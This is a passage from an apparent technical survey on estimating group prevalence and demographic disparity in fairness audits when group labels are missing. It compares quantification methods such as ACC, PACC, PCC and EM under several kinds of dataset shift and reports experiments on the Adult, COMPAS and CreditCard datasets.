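EM did worse as the number of classes grew. Even with recalibration, it increased the average error by 13% with five classes and by 251% with 37, and it often failed to converge. This matters for attributes such as ethnicity, which may have five or more categories. Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only when the classifier has been recalibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is substantial.

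Alexandari and colleagues, by contrast, got good results with ten classes and even with 100. The amount of labelled data may explain much of the disagreement. In those tests, Alexandari and colleagues had between 2,000 and 10,000 labelled images for calibration alone, whereas Esuli and colleagues used the same 1,000 stories for training and calibration, or about 27 for each class when there were 37 classes. The comparisons also differ, since Esuli and colleagues tested EM against CC rather than ACC. Neither study used demographic groups, so the safest lesson for an audit is that EM needs good calibration, on which both studies agree.

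Both studies also created the shift by resampling whole classes, which satisfies the assumption of prior probability shift by design. Under that assumption EM is Fisher consistent, a result that Saerens and Decaestecker credit to Tasche, and it stays correct under a somewhat wider class of shifts, which the next section describes. The auditor's choice of whom to label can break the assumption. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, tested EM on labelled examples picked by active learning, in which a classifier's scores determine which records a person labels next. EM failed to improve the individual probabilities. They attribute the failure to the distribution of the chosen examples, not to the size of the shift. An auditor who surveyed only the applicants whose group was most uncertain would run a similar risk.

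### Recent work on calibration and quantification

EM's dependence on calibration is part of a more general connection between calibration and prevalence estimation. Moreo proved in 2025 that a perfect solution to either problem would also solve the other perfectly. If a classifier is calibrated on the deployment data, the average of its probabilities is the prevalence. Conversely, an auditor with a perfect quantifier could estimate the prevalence among all the people who share a given score and use the result as their calibrated probability.

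Calibrating a classifier for an unlabelled population is therefore no easier than estimating the prevalence there. Platt scaling calibrates the classifier only for the auxiliary sample. EM can adapt this calibration to the deployment data only because prior probability shift reduces the unknown change to a single number. EM does not otherwise improve the classifier. It raises or lowers everyone's probability without changing their order, so it cannot distinguish people whom the classifier could not already tell apart.

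Some newer methods, such as KDEy, rely less on calibration. Moreo reports strong results for KDEy in recent evaluations. It uses the labelled data to estimate a smooth distribution of the classifier's scores in each group, then finds the mixture of these distributions with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the deployment scores. Minimising that divergence is equivalent to maximising a likelihood, as in EM, but the group distributions come directly from labelled people. The scores can therefore be miscalibrated, but the auditor needs enough labelled people in each group to estimate a whole distribution.

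*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents LEIP, a method that replaces EM's repeated averaging with a running count.

1. Assign the most confidently classified records to their likeliest class, and calculate the share of each class among them.
2. Take the remaining records in order of decreasing confidence. Update each one's probabilities with the current shares, as in the expectation step, assign it to the likeliest class, and recalculate the shares.
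3. Update the original probabilities of all records with the final shares, and count the likeliest classes.

In its first step, LEIP keeps a percentage of the records equal to the lowest true positive rate of any class in the labelled data. If that rate is 80%, for example, LEIP starts with the 80% of records that have the most confident predictions.

LEIP never averages probabilities, so their exact values matter less. It requires only that the most likely class be correct after each update, a weaker condition than the calibration EM requires. In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), LEIP consistently had lower error than EM across several kinds of recalibration and sizes of shift.

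Classifiers can be very accurate on such images, and Zhang and colleagues assume that most records receive a confident and correct prediction. Group classifiers based on a neighbourhood or a surname are often far less confident and accurate. In the two-score cell, everyone with a high score has the same probability and so gets the same label. LEIP could return only 0%, 32% or 100%, however many records the auditor had, so it could not return the true prevalence of 20%.

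## What must stay the same between the labelled sample and deployment

Each estimator in the previous sections is reliable only if what it takes from the auxiliary sample still holds for the people the audited model has decided on. ACC takes two error rates, PCC takes the group probabilities, and EM takes the strength of the evidence that each score gives about a person's group. No estimator is reliable under every kind of change, so the auditor has to ask how the two sets of people came to differ.

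### Fisher consistency

ACC and EM are both Fisher consistent under prior probability shift, as mentioned earlier. Tasche defines the property as follows. Let $Q$ be the population behind one decision cell of the deployment data, and let $T(Q)$ be the estimate that a method would return if it had the features of everyone in that population. The method is Fisher consistent for a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of populations if

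$$T(Q) = Q(S=1) \quad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

The definition always refers to a family, so a method that is consistent under one kind of shift may fail under another.

Tasche treats Fisher consistency as a minimum requirement, since an inconsistent method can settle on a wrong answer however much data it receives. Consistency does not show how large the errors will be with 500 records. CDE-Iterate, which had done well in earlier comparisons, fails the requirement. It counts predicted labels, adjusts the classifier's cut-off based on the count, and repeats. Tasche applied it to a population with a single normally distributed feature, changing only the prevalence, from 50% in training to 10%. ACC and EM both returned 10%, while CDE-Iterate returned 1.2%.

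### What EM tolerates

EM is also consistent for a wider family. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of the features in groups 1 and 0 in the auxiliary cell, and let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be the densities in the matching deployment cell. Prior probability shift requires $h_1=f_1$ and $h_0=f_0$. EM needs only their ratio to stay the same:

$$\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)} = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = R(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

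Tasche calls this an invariant density ratio. It is enough because EM's log-likelihood depends on the features only through $R$. With unlimited data, the maximum lies where

$$E_Q\left[\frac{R(X)-1}{1+\pi\,(R(X)-1)}\right] = 0.$$

Let $R=h_1/h_0$ and let $\pi$ be the true prevalence. The fraction becomes $(h_1-h_0)/h$, where $h=\pi h_1+(1-\pi)h_0$ is the density of the features in the deployment cell. To average the fraction over the cell, we multiply it by $h$ and integrate, which leaves the integral of $h_1-h_0$. Both densities integrate to one, so this integral is zero and the true prevalence solves the equation.

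The four-score example from the previous section shows the difference from ACC. Suppose that extreme scores become rarer in both groups:

| Score | Group 1, sample | Group 0, sample | Group 1, deployment | Group 0, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 5% | 30% | 3% |
| Fairly high | 30% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| Fairly low | 15% | 30% | 16% | 32% |
| Very low | 5% | 50% | 4% | 40% |

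A very high score is still ten times as common in group 1 as in group 0, and the other three ratios are unchanged too. If the true prevalence in deployment is 20%, EM returns 20%. ACC returns 30.7%, because the false positive rate has risen from 20% to 28%. PACC returns 26.6%.

This extra tolerance is limited. In another of Tasche's examples, the density ratio in deployment was the square root of the ratio in training, so each feature value was weaker evidence of the class. When the true prevalence was 10%, EM estimated 20.2% and ACC 21.9%. CDE-Iterate came closest, at 9.1%, so a method that fails under prior probability shift can still happen to do well under a different kind of shift.

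The conditions can be relaxed in another way. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, point out that the features themselves may change, provided that the distribution of the classifier's output within each group does not. They call this weak prior shift. If applicants in both groups change jobs but the group classifier ignores occupation, for example, the change does no harm. The algebra of each method gives an even smaller requirement:

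| Method | What must carry over within each decision cell |
|---|---|
| ACC | The true and false positive rates |
| PACC | The average probability in each group |
| EM | The ratio of the two groups' score densities |
| PCC | The share of group 1 at each score |

### Covariate shift

PCC's requirement holds under covariate shift, when the mix of features changes but the probability of group membership given the features does not. If $p(x)$ is the correct probability in the auxiliary cell, it is also correct in the deployment cell, and so

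$$E_Q[p(X)] = E_Q[Q(S=1\mid X)] = Q(S=1).$$

Correcting this estimate makes it worse. In the North and South example, group 1 makes up 11.5% of approved northerners and 35.7% of approved southerners. Southerners are 35% of the approved people in the auxiliary sample. Suppose the bank then advertises in the South until southerners are 50% of approved applicants, while the group shares in each neighbourhood stay the same. The true prevalence of group 1 among approved applicants rises from 20% to 23.6%, and PCC, using the probabilities for approved people, gives exactly 23.6%.

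ACC with a cut-off that labels southerners as group 1 returns

$$\frac{0.50-0.281}{0.625-0.281} = 63.6\%.$$

PACC and EM give the same figure. All three attribute the extra southerners to a rise in group 1's share. Because 28% of approved group 0 members also live in the South, compared with 62.5% of approved group 1 members, only a very large rise could produce so many southerners. If the denied cell has not changed and the approval rate is still 40%, the true disparity is −17.7 points but the corrected estimate is +22.7, so an auditor would name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

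An auditor can instead correct the error rates. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, work with social networks, where the labelled people may come from a different part of the network than the people of interest. They weight each labelled person by $\rho(x)$, the density of the person's features in deployment divided by their density in the sample. The true positive rate becomes

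$$\text{TPR}_Q = \frac{E[\hat{S}\,\rho(X)\mid S=1]}{E[\rho(X)\mid S=1]},$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the predicted label and the averages run over labelled members of group 1. The false positive rate has the same form for group 0. In the example, approved northerners get a weight of 0.50/0.65 and approved southerners 0.50/0.35. The rates become 0.756 and 0.421, and ACC returns the correct 23.6%. (With exact weights, the weighted share of group 1 in the sample is also 23.6%, so the correction is not strictly necessary.)

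The auditor has to estimate the weights, and Moreo describes a calibration method that does this by training a classifier to distinguish sample records from deployment records. Weighting cannot help with people whose features never occur in the sample. González and colleagues cite later work by Tasche showing that PCC also needs the sample to cover every kind of person found in deployment.

The origin of the data can help indicate which shift to expect. Damke and Hüllermeier's typical source of prior probability shift is a case-control study, which fixes the numbers of ill and healthy people. Their typical source of covariate shift is a survey taken in a different region from the population of interest. Tasche adds that prior probability shift suits problems in which the class causes the features. Ethnicity influences surname and, less directly, address. But rents, jobs and migration also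 affect where people live, and these can change within a group.

### Experiments with several kinds of shift

Most tests of quantifiers create the shift by resampling whole classes, which favours the corrected methods. González and colleagues tested other shifts using Amazon reviews of books and electronics, classed as positive or negative. They trained each logistic regression classifier on the words of 5,000 reviews and used test sets of 500 reviews each. They measured the average absolute error in the estimated share of positive reviews.

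They changed the mix of books and electronics between training and testing to imitate covariate shift. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points, for classifiers trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

| Change from training to testing | CC | ACC | PCC | PACC | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share rises from 50% to 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
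| Share of books rises by 50 points | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Both of these | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Electronics only to books only | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| Electronics only to books only, and positive share rises to 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 23.6 |

PCC was the most accurate when only the products changed, and EM when only the positive share changed. When both changed moderately, the corrected methods were much better than CC and PCC. When the products changed completely and the positive share rose, every method was off by about 20 points.

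González and colleagues conclude that PCC is advisable only when the prevalence is unlikely to change much. Their conclusion is consistent with the theory, because they raised the positive share by resampling reviews within each product category, which also changes the probability that a review with given words is positive. In the street example, by contrast, the prevalence changed only because the mix of neighbourhoods did, and PCC estimated the new prevalence exactly.

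Tasche notes that covariate shift and an invariant density ratio are the same thing when the prevalence does not change, so EM should be consistent in that case if the classifier's probabilities are correct. In the fourth row, EM is still off by 20 points. The classifier was trained only on electronics reviews and has not learned much of the vocabulary of book reviews, and the resulting miscalibration seems to have increased EM's error far more than PCC's.

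Another experiment is closer to what could happen in an audit. González and colleagues raised or lowered the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive book reviews. They call this local covariate shift, which arises when a class contains hidden subclasses and one of them grows. All the corrected methods were less accurate than under an ordinary change in prevalence. CC and PCC were more accurate, but only because the classifier happened to recognise positive book reviews more easily than positive electronics reviews, which offset part of the usual bias.

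The true positive rate can also change when the mix of subgroups within a group changes. Suppose that group 1 consists of two communities, and that the group classifier recognises 95% of the denied members of one and 55% of the other. If the first community supplies three-quarters of group 1's denied members, the group's true positive rate is 85%. If its share falls to three-eighths, the rate falls to 70%, even though the rate within each community is unchanged. With labels for the two communities, the auditor could treat them as separate groups, and the change in their shares would again be prior probability shift.

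Finally, González and colleagues changed the meaning of the classes by altering how many stars a review needed to count as positive. As they expected, every method failed. An audit has the same problem if the survey's definition of group 1 includes people of mixed heritage and the auditor's does not.

### When the auxiliary sample already gives the answer

Prior probability shift has an awkward consequence for audits if it holds for all applicants together. Suppose that the audited model decides by a fixed rule, $\hat{Y}=h(X)$, and that the distribution of $X$ within each group is the same in the auxiliary sample, $P$, and in deployment, $Q$. Then

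$$Q(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=s) = Q(h(X)=1\mid S=s) = P(h(X)=1\mid S=s).$$

The approval rate within each group is the same in the labelled sample and in deployment, so the auditor can run the model on the labelled people, calculate each group's approval rate and subtract one from the other. It does not matter if the sample contains too many members of group 1, because each rate is calculated within a single group. ACC or EM would estimate the same difference with more noise.

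In their experiments, Fabris and colleagues deliberately make the disparity differ between the auxiliary sample and the test data, because otherwise a practitioner could calculate it on the auxiliary sample and would not need to estimate it on the test data.

A correction is therefore useful only if the group rates differ between the two datasets. By the equation above, the features within at least one group must then differ too. What can still stay the same is the distribution of features within each combination of group and decision:

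$$Q(X\mid S,\hat{Y}) = P(X\mid S,\hat{Y}).$$

The procedure of Fabris and colleagues recovers the true disparity under prior probability shift inside each decision cell. The numbers of approved and denied people in each group can change freely, but each combination of group and decision, such as approved members of group 1, must have the same mix of features in deployment as in the sample. If the group rates also match, so do the features within each group, and counting is enough.

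Counting fails in the bank's survey, giving group rates of 31.8% and 46.4% instead of the correct 25.0% and 47.1%. ACC works there because the example assumes that the within-cell condition holds. In practice, whether it holds depends on why the sample differs from the applicants.

**Selective disclosure.** Suppose that the bank sent its survey to all 10,000 applicants after deciding their applications. The numbers of respondents then imply these response rates:

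| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Denied | 12.5% | 8.3% |

If everyone in the same box of this table was equally likely to answer, the respondents in each box are a random draw from it. Their features have the right distribution, and the within-cell condition holds. The appropriate method depends on what influences a person's willingness to answer:

| Chance of answering depends on | Suitable method |
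|---|---|
| Group only | Count the group rates in the sample |
| Decision only | Combine the sample's prevalence in each cell with the bank's actual approval rate |
| Group and decision | ACC or EM in each cell |
| Features only | PCC with calibrated probabilities |
| Group and features | None of these in general |

The last row is a serious possibility, since older applicants may be more willing to answer, and members of group 1 may be more willing at every age. The third row also requires that people knew the bank's decision when they answered, or that their willingness happened to vary with it. If the people in the auxiliary sample never applied, and the auditor only runs the model on their records, they had no decision to react to.

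Suppose the auxiliary sample matched the applicants when the bank collected it, with group rates of 25.0% and 47.1%. Incomes in group 1 then fall, and half of its members in each income band above the lowest drop one band. The model approves people in the top two bands, and the group classifier is more likely to label people with low incomes as group 1.

| Income band | Decision | Share of group 1 before | Share after | Labelled 1 |
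|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Approve | 12.5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Upper middle | Approve | 12.5% | 12.5% | 70% |
| Lower middle | Deny | 25% | 18.75% | 75% |
| Low | Deny | 50% | 62.5% | 90% |

Group 1's approval rate falls to 18.75%, and the disparity widens from −22.1 to −28.3 points. The within-cell condition fails because the approved members of group 1 are poorer than before and the mix of denied members has also changed. The true positive rate rises from 0.60 to 0.63 among the approved and from 0.85 to 0.87 among the denied.

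The resulting error is small in this case. ACC with the old error rates gives a disparity of −28.0 points, whereas counting in the old sample would still give −22.1. If the classifier used postcodes instead of incomes and nobody moved house, the true positive rates would fall slightly and ACC would give −28.9. A violated assumption is therefore not enough reason to abandon the correction. Whether to abandon it depends on how much the classifier's accuracy varies among people in the same group and cell.

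If the bank adopts a stricter decision threshold, it denies some applicants it would have approved before, so the auditor has to split the labelled people into approved and denied again. If the sample represents the features of each group, its group rates under the new threshold are correct and counting is enough.

If willingness to answer depended on the old decision, the people denied under the new threshold are a mixture of old approvals and old denials whose proportions differ between the sample and deployment. The auditor can correct for this by using three cells: approved under both thresholds, approved only under the old one, and denied under both. The within-cell condition holds in each cell, so the auditor can estimate the three prevalences separately and combine the last two, weighted by cell size.

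**A retrained model.** The same reasoning applies if the bank retrains its model on the same features. But if the new version uses information that the sample lacks, such as bank transactions, the auditor cannot run it on the labelled people to see whom it would approve. If the bank trained the new model on the people in the auxiliary sample, the model may have fitted their individual repayment records, and its decisions about them may differ from its decisions about similar people outside the sample.

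### An error that looks plausible

A change in the group classifier's accuracy can mislead an audit without producing any impossible numbers. Suppose that its true positive rate among the denied falls from 0.85 to 0.70 after the survey, perhaps through the change in communities described above. The classifier now labels 1,680 of the 2,400 denied members of group 1 correctly and still mislabels 900 members of group 0, which makes 2,580 of 6,000, or 43%. The auditor, who does not know about the change, computes

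$$\hat\pi_D = \frac{0.43-0.25}{0.85-0.25} = 30\%.$$

The true figure is 40%. With the correct 20% for the approved, Bayes' rule gives group rates of 30.8% and 43.2%. The estimated disparity is −12.5 points instead of −22.1, which understates it by nearly half.

In general, if the error rates in deployment are $\text{TPR}'$ and $\text{FPR}'$, ACC's error with unlimited data is

$$\hat\pi-\pi = \frac{\pi\,(\text{TPR}'-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,(\text{FPR}'-\text{FPR})}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

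The formula does not include the number of deployment records, so a larger audit would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. A similar change in both cells causes less error. If the true positive rate among the approved also fell by 0.15, the estimated disparity would be −20.4 points.

An outside figure for group 1's share of all applicants would help check the two estimates, which together imply a share of 26%. If a reliable source puts the share at 32%, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. A match would be less conclusive, as the example with pooled error rates showed.

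### What data can refute

Unlabelled deployment data can sometimes show that prior probability shift is false. If it holds in a cell, the distribution of scores in deployment must be a mixture of the two distributions in the auxiliary sample. Writing $F$ for cumulative distributions of the group classifier's score, there must be some $p$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$F_{\text{deployment}} = p\,F_1 + (1-p)\,F_0.$$

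Vaz and colleagues built a test on this fact, and knew of no earlier test of the assumption. Its statistic $T$ is the distance between the deployment distribution and the closest mixture. One suitable measure is the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. Some distance will appear by chance, so they use simulation to decide how much is too much:

1. Compute $T$ from the labelled and unlabelled scores.
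2. Estimate the prevalence, for instance with ACC.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the scores of each labelled group.
4. Draw artificial labelled and unlabelled samples of the original sizes from these curves, mixing the groups at the estimated prevalence, and compute $T$ again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial values at least as large as the real one.

An auditor would run the test separately for approved and denied applicants. The test requires scores because, with only two labels, any observed share of positive labels between the false and true positive rates is a possible mixture, so there is nothing to test.

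The four-score example shows how the test can detect a shift. Matching the 8.4% of records with very high scores would require a prevalence of 7.6%, but matching the 30% with fairly high scores would require 100%. Even the closest mixture is 6.9 points away in Kolmogorov distance. With enough data, the test would rightly reject prior probability shift, since ACC is off by more than ten points in this example. EM is still exactly right because the density ratio has not changed. A rejection means that at least one group's scores have changed, but some estimates may still be correct.

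Passing the test is weak evidence that the assumption holds. In simulations with four families of score distributions, Vaz and colleagues found that the test kept its false alarm rate at 5% and usually detected violations, but in one setting it could not. Labelled scores were centred on 0 in one class and on 2 in the other, and 60% of the unlabelled population belonged to the second class. When the first class's scores in deployment also moved to 2, the whole population looked like the second class. A mixture with $p=1$ therefore fitted perfectly, and an estimator would have returned 100% instead of 60%.

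The test could also miss the bank's error. Suppose the scores of a quarter of the denied members of group 1 shift to follow group 0's distribution, while the rest stay the same. The true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.70, as in the failure above. The deployment scores are then an exact mixture of the original distributions, with a weight of 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, on group 1. The test would not detect the change, however much unlabelled data the bank had, and ACC, PACC and EM would all give an estimate of 30%.

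The likelihood ratio test from the previous section does not help here because, as Vaz and colleagues point out, it assumes prior probability shift. González and colleagues see no general way to identify the type of shift reliably. An auditor who cannot defend an assumption can instead report bounds, which the section on uncertainty covers.

### Checking with fresh labels

The auditor can get stronger evidence by finding out the group of some people in the deployment data. If the auditor draws 100 denied applicants at random and all of them disclose their group, about 40 will belong to group 1. In the failure example, the group classifier will label about 28 of those 40 as group 1, compared with the 34 expected from the old rate of 0.85. Given the size of the original survey, that gap is about 2.4 standard errors. Comparing the prevalences is less sensitive, because the gap between 40% in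 the new labels and 30% from ACC is about 1.7 standard errors, so the error rates themselves are worth checking. But if many people refuse to answer, the new labels will have the same problem of selective disclosure as the original survey.

Fresh labels can also improve an estimate when the assumption holds. Vaz and colleagues combine the prevalence among the newly labelled people, $\hat\pi_L$, with the corrected estimate, $\hat\pi_R$:

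$$\hat\pi_C = w\,\hat\pi_R + (1-w)\,\hat\pi_L, \qquad w = \frac{\text{MSE}(\hat\pi_L)}{\text{MSE}(\hat\pi_L)+\text{MSE}(\hat\pi_R)}.$$

The estimate with the lower mean squared error (MSE) gets more weight. In tests on five datasets with 10 to 50 fresh labels, combining the two estimates reduced the typical error by roughly 30% when they were about equally accurate. When one was much more accurate, the combination did about as well as that one.

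The weights assume that the corrected estimate has no bias. In the failure example, the formula would give ACC about 70% of the weight because its calculated error is smaller than that of 100 fresh labels. The combined estimate would be about 33%. An auditor should therefore compare the error rates before averaging and, if they differ, rely on the fresh labels or use them to estimate new rates.

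## Experiments on estimating demographic disparity

Most of the tests described so far used images, news stories or product reviews, and measured errors in prevalence estimates. Fabris and colleagues ran the founding study of ACC and EM as estimators of demographic disparity. They estimated the disparity more than 700,000 times, under five kinds of change in the data, and compared each estimate with the true value.

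### Data and procedure

The study used three public datasets that record each person's group.

| | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | US survey respondents, 1994 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 | Customers of a Taiwanese bank, 2005 |
| Records | 45,222 | 5,278 | 30,000 |
| Features | 84 | 6 | 81 |
| Group 1 | Men (67.5%) | White defendants (39.8%) | Men (39.6%) |
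| Group 0 | Women | Black defendants | Women |
| Favourable prediction | Income above $50,000 | No reoffending within two years | No default next month |

The researchers trained the audited models themselves, and all were logistic regressions. For COMPAS, a dataset named after a commercial risk-assessment tool, they audited their own model rather than the tool itself. They removed the family relationship column from the Adult dataset because the values "husband" and "wife" almost reveal a person's sex.

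The experiments split each dataset into three equal parts. One part trained the audited model, another served as the auxiliary sample, and the third served as the deployment data, whose group labels were hidden from the quantifiers. The experiments used five random splits and all six ways of assigning the parts to these roles. Tests that required resampling used ten samples each time.

| Test | What the researchers changed | What it imitates |
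|---|---|---|
| Shifted deployment data | The share of group 1 in one decision cell of the deployment data, from 0% to 100% | A population that changes after the survey |
| Shifted auxiliary sample | The share of group 1 in one decision cell of the auxiliary sample, from 10% to 90% | Groups that answer surveys at different rates |
| Smaller auxiliary sample | The number of labelled people, from 1,000 up to the whole part | Low response rates |
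| Skewed training data | Which records trained the audited model | Biased data collection |
| Flipped outcomes | The outcomes recorded in the model's training data | Group-dependent errors in the records, such as missed diagnoses |

Besides CC, PCC, ACC, PACC and EM, they tested HDy, which resembles KDEy but compares histograms of the classifier's scores, and a trivial baseline that reuses the auxiliary sample's prevalences as its estimates. The tables below give the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimated and true disparity. An error of 0.01 is one percentage point. Unless stated otherwise, the group classifier is a logistic regression.

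### Shifted deployment data

In the first test, the researchers drew 500 approved and 500 denied people from the deployment part and set the share of group 1 among either the approved or the denied people. On Adult, the disparity in the auxiliary sample was about 0.3 in favour of men. Resampling produced disparities from −0.7 to 0.9 in the deployment data.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
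|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary prevalences | 0.397 | 0.349 | 0.334 |
| CC | 0.382 | 0.541 | 0.345 |
| PCC | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.325 |
| ACC | 0.103 | 0.495 | 0.341 |
| PACC | 0.061 | 0.252 | 0.259 |
| HDy | 0.110 | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| EM | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.190 |

EM was the most accurate method on all three datasets. On Adult, its error was one-seventh that of the baseline, which ignores the deployment records and assumes nothing has changed. 85% of EM's estimates on Adult were within 10 points of the truth. ACC also did well on Adult, but its error was slightly higher than the baseline's on CreditCard and much higher on COMPAS.

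Even EM's average error of 0.169 on COMPAS is large for an audit. In the loan example, where the true disparity is −22.1 points, an error of 17 points would produce an estimate of about −5 or −39, so the auditor would report either near-parity or a severe gap. EM was within 10 points of the truth in 39% of the COMPAS runs and off by more than 20 points in a third of them.

The averages also give equal weight to every share from 0% to 100%, including a denied cell with no men. CC and PCC are least accurate in such extreme cases because their errors grow as the deployment prevalence moves further from the auxiliary prevalence. On Adult, the errors of ACC, PACC and EM stayed fairly level except when the denied cell was entirely men. Women then made up less than 10% of the deployment data, and dividing by such a small share magnified every method's error.

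### A shifted auxiliary sample of 1,000 people

The first test used auxiliary samples of about 15,000 people on Adult and 10,000 on CreditCard, far more than most voluntary surveys would yield. In the second test, the researchers cut the auxiliary sample to 500 approved and 500 denied people and shifted its group shares, leaving the deployment data unchanged.

The motivation was that some people are less willing than others to disclose their demographic group. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were less comfortable on average than white patients. People who expect a denial may be especially reluctant to answer.

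| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary prevalences | 0.295 | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| CC | 0.230 | 0.498 | 0.429 |
| PCC | 0.213 | 0.264 | 0.204 |
| ACC | 0.159 | 0.469 | 0.535 |
| PACC | 0.112 | 0.338 | 0.512 |
| HDy | 0.219 | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| EM | 0.081 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| EM with a support vector machine | 0.095 | 0.297 | 0.445 |

ACC's error on CreditCard was 0.535, more than twice the baseline's. This does not contradict the theory, because Fisher consistency guarantees a correct estimate only with unlimited data. When group 1 made up 10% of a labelled cell, ACC estimated the true positive rate from 50 people. On Adult, some of its errors reached −1.3. In those cases it estimated the disparity as −1, which would mean that the model approved every woman and no man, when the true disparity was 0.3.

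EM was again the most accurate method, but on CreditCard its error was only slightly lower than PCC's (0.171 versus 0.204). The researchers then replaced the logistic regression with a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest-margin boundary. Its scores are not probabilities, so they converted them with Platt scaling. With this classifier, EM's error on CreditCard rose to 0.445, while PCC's barely changed, at 0.209.

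Poor calibration is the most likely cause. If so, the pattern is the opposite of the one in the Reuters experiments, where EM did well with Platt scaling and badly with an uncalibrated logistic regression. Text classifiers use far more features and can overfit more easily, which may explain the difference. The evidence favours EM with a particular classifier, so an auditor should check the combination on people whose group labels are known before relying on it.

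### No shift at all

The third test changed only the size of the auxiliary sample. Labelled people were drawn at random, so the sample had the same make-up as the deployment data. The errors below are averages over five sample sizes.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary prevalences | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| CC | 0.120 | 0.353 | 0.177 |
| PCC | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
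| ACC | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.337 |
| PACC | 0.055 | 0.265 | 0.299 |
| HDy | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| EM | 0.025 | 0.135 | 0.053 |

PCC and the trivial baseline easily outperformed the other methods. PCC's probabilities were calibrated for the deployment data, and its group classifier used the same features as the audited model, which also eliminated the covariance error described earlier. The baseline did well because its assumption that nothing had changed was correct.

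The corrections were unnecessary in this test, and using them increased the error. An auditor who chose EM over PCC would have added about one point of error on Adult and more than ten on COMPAS. On CreditCard, ACC added 32 points.

An auditor can use these figures and those for shifted data to judge when EM is worthwhile. The error from reusing old prevalences is roughly equal to the change in disparity. On CreditCard, EM's average error was about 5 points without a shift and 19 with the shifted deployment data, so the disparity would have to change by somewhere between 5 and 19 points before EM became the better choice. On Adult, a change of 3 to 6 points would be enough.

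### Changes to the audited model

The last two tests left the auxiliary and deployment data alone and distorted the audited model instead, by training it on 500 skewed records.

In one test, the researchers varied the share of training records in which outcome and group coincided, which on the Adult dataset means high-income men and low-income women. When this share is near 100%, the model can hardly distinguish income from sex. In the other test, they flipped outcomes in the data until a chosen share of men were recorded as high-income and the same share of women as low-income.

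Both tests produced models with very different disparities, but every method except CC had an average error of 0.03 or less on Adult. In the flipping test, CC went from severely underestimating the disparity to severely overestimating it as the true disparity rose. PCC and the auxiliary prevalences were again the most accurate, with errors of 0.008 to 0.009 on Adult and below 0.03 on the other datasets. ACC's errors on COMPAS were 0.349 and 0.392. The baseline's success is consistent with the previous section's argument that a change of model alone does not justify a correction.

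Fabris and colleagues also audited a decision tree designed to be fair. It was trained with a method by Agarwal and co-authors that adjusts the penalty for each prediction according to the person's group. The method needs group labels only during training, so a company could easily end up with such a model and no way to monitor it. The tree's disparity was 0.017, about a tenth that of an ordinary logistic regression.

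With shifted deployment data, the quantifiers behaved much as before. CC and PCC had large biases, while ACC, PACC, HDy and EM had small errors. However, resampling had again imposed large disparities, so the experiment does not test whether an auditor could confirm the tree's own disparity of 1.7 points. In the main experiments, EM's average error on Adult without any shift was 2.5 points. With an error that large, an auditor could report that the disparity was small but not whether it was zero.

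A final experiment used a single quantifier for both decision cells instead of one for each. PACC and EM became clearly less accurate, as the earlier example with pooled error rates suggests. PCC hardly changed, and with the auxiliary sample of 1,000 it improved slightly, because the single classifier was trained on twice as many people.

### What the resampling builds in

The design of the two shift tests favours the corrected methods. To create a denied cell of 500 people with 20% men, the researchers drew 100 denied men and 400 denied women at random. Apart from chance differences, the 100 men had the same mix of features as denied men in the auxiliary sample. The within-cell condition that ACC and EM require therefore held in every run.

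These tests measure how much accuracy the corrections lose to small samples and weak classifiers when their central assumption is true, but provide no evidence about what happens when it is false. Fabris and colleagues motivate the first test with seasonal change, moves to new places and people adapting their behaviour to the model. Any of these would probably also change the features within each group, and every method failed under severe forms of that combination in the review experiments of González and colleagues.

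The second test is closer to its motivation, since reluctance to disclose could well depend on group and decision. But if age or income also affects who answers, random draws within each combination of group and decision are an overly optimistic model of disclosure.

All 700,000 estimates come from just three datasets. Each was divided at random, so no auxiliary sample came from a different year, city or survey than its deployment data. The many repetitions reduce the noise in the averages but don't add new populations. The results for two groups may not carry over to five or six, where EM did badly in the Reuters experiments.

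### Why Adult is easier

ACC's error in the first test was 0.103 on Adult and 0.495 on COMPAS. Fabris and colleagues suggest that group membership is harder to predict on COMPAS and CreditCard. They do not report how accurate those group classifiers were, but the suggestion is plausible for COMPAS because a defendant's age, criminal record and type of charge reveal little about race. Adult includes details such as occupation, which differed considerably between men and women in 1994.

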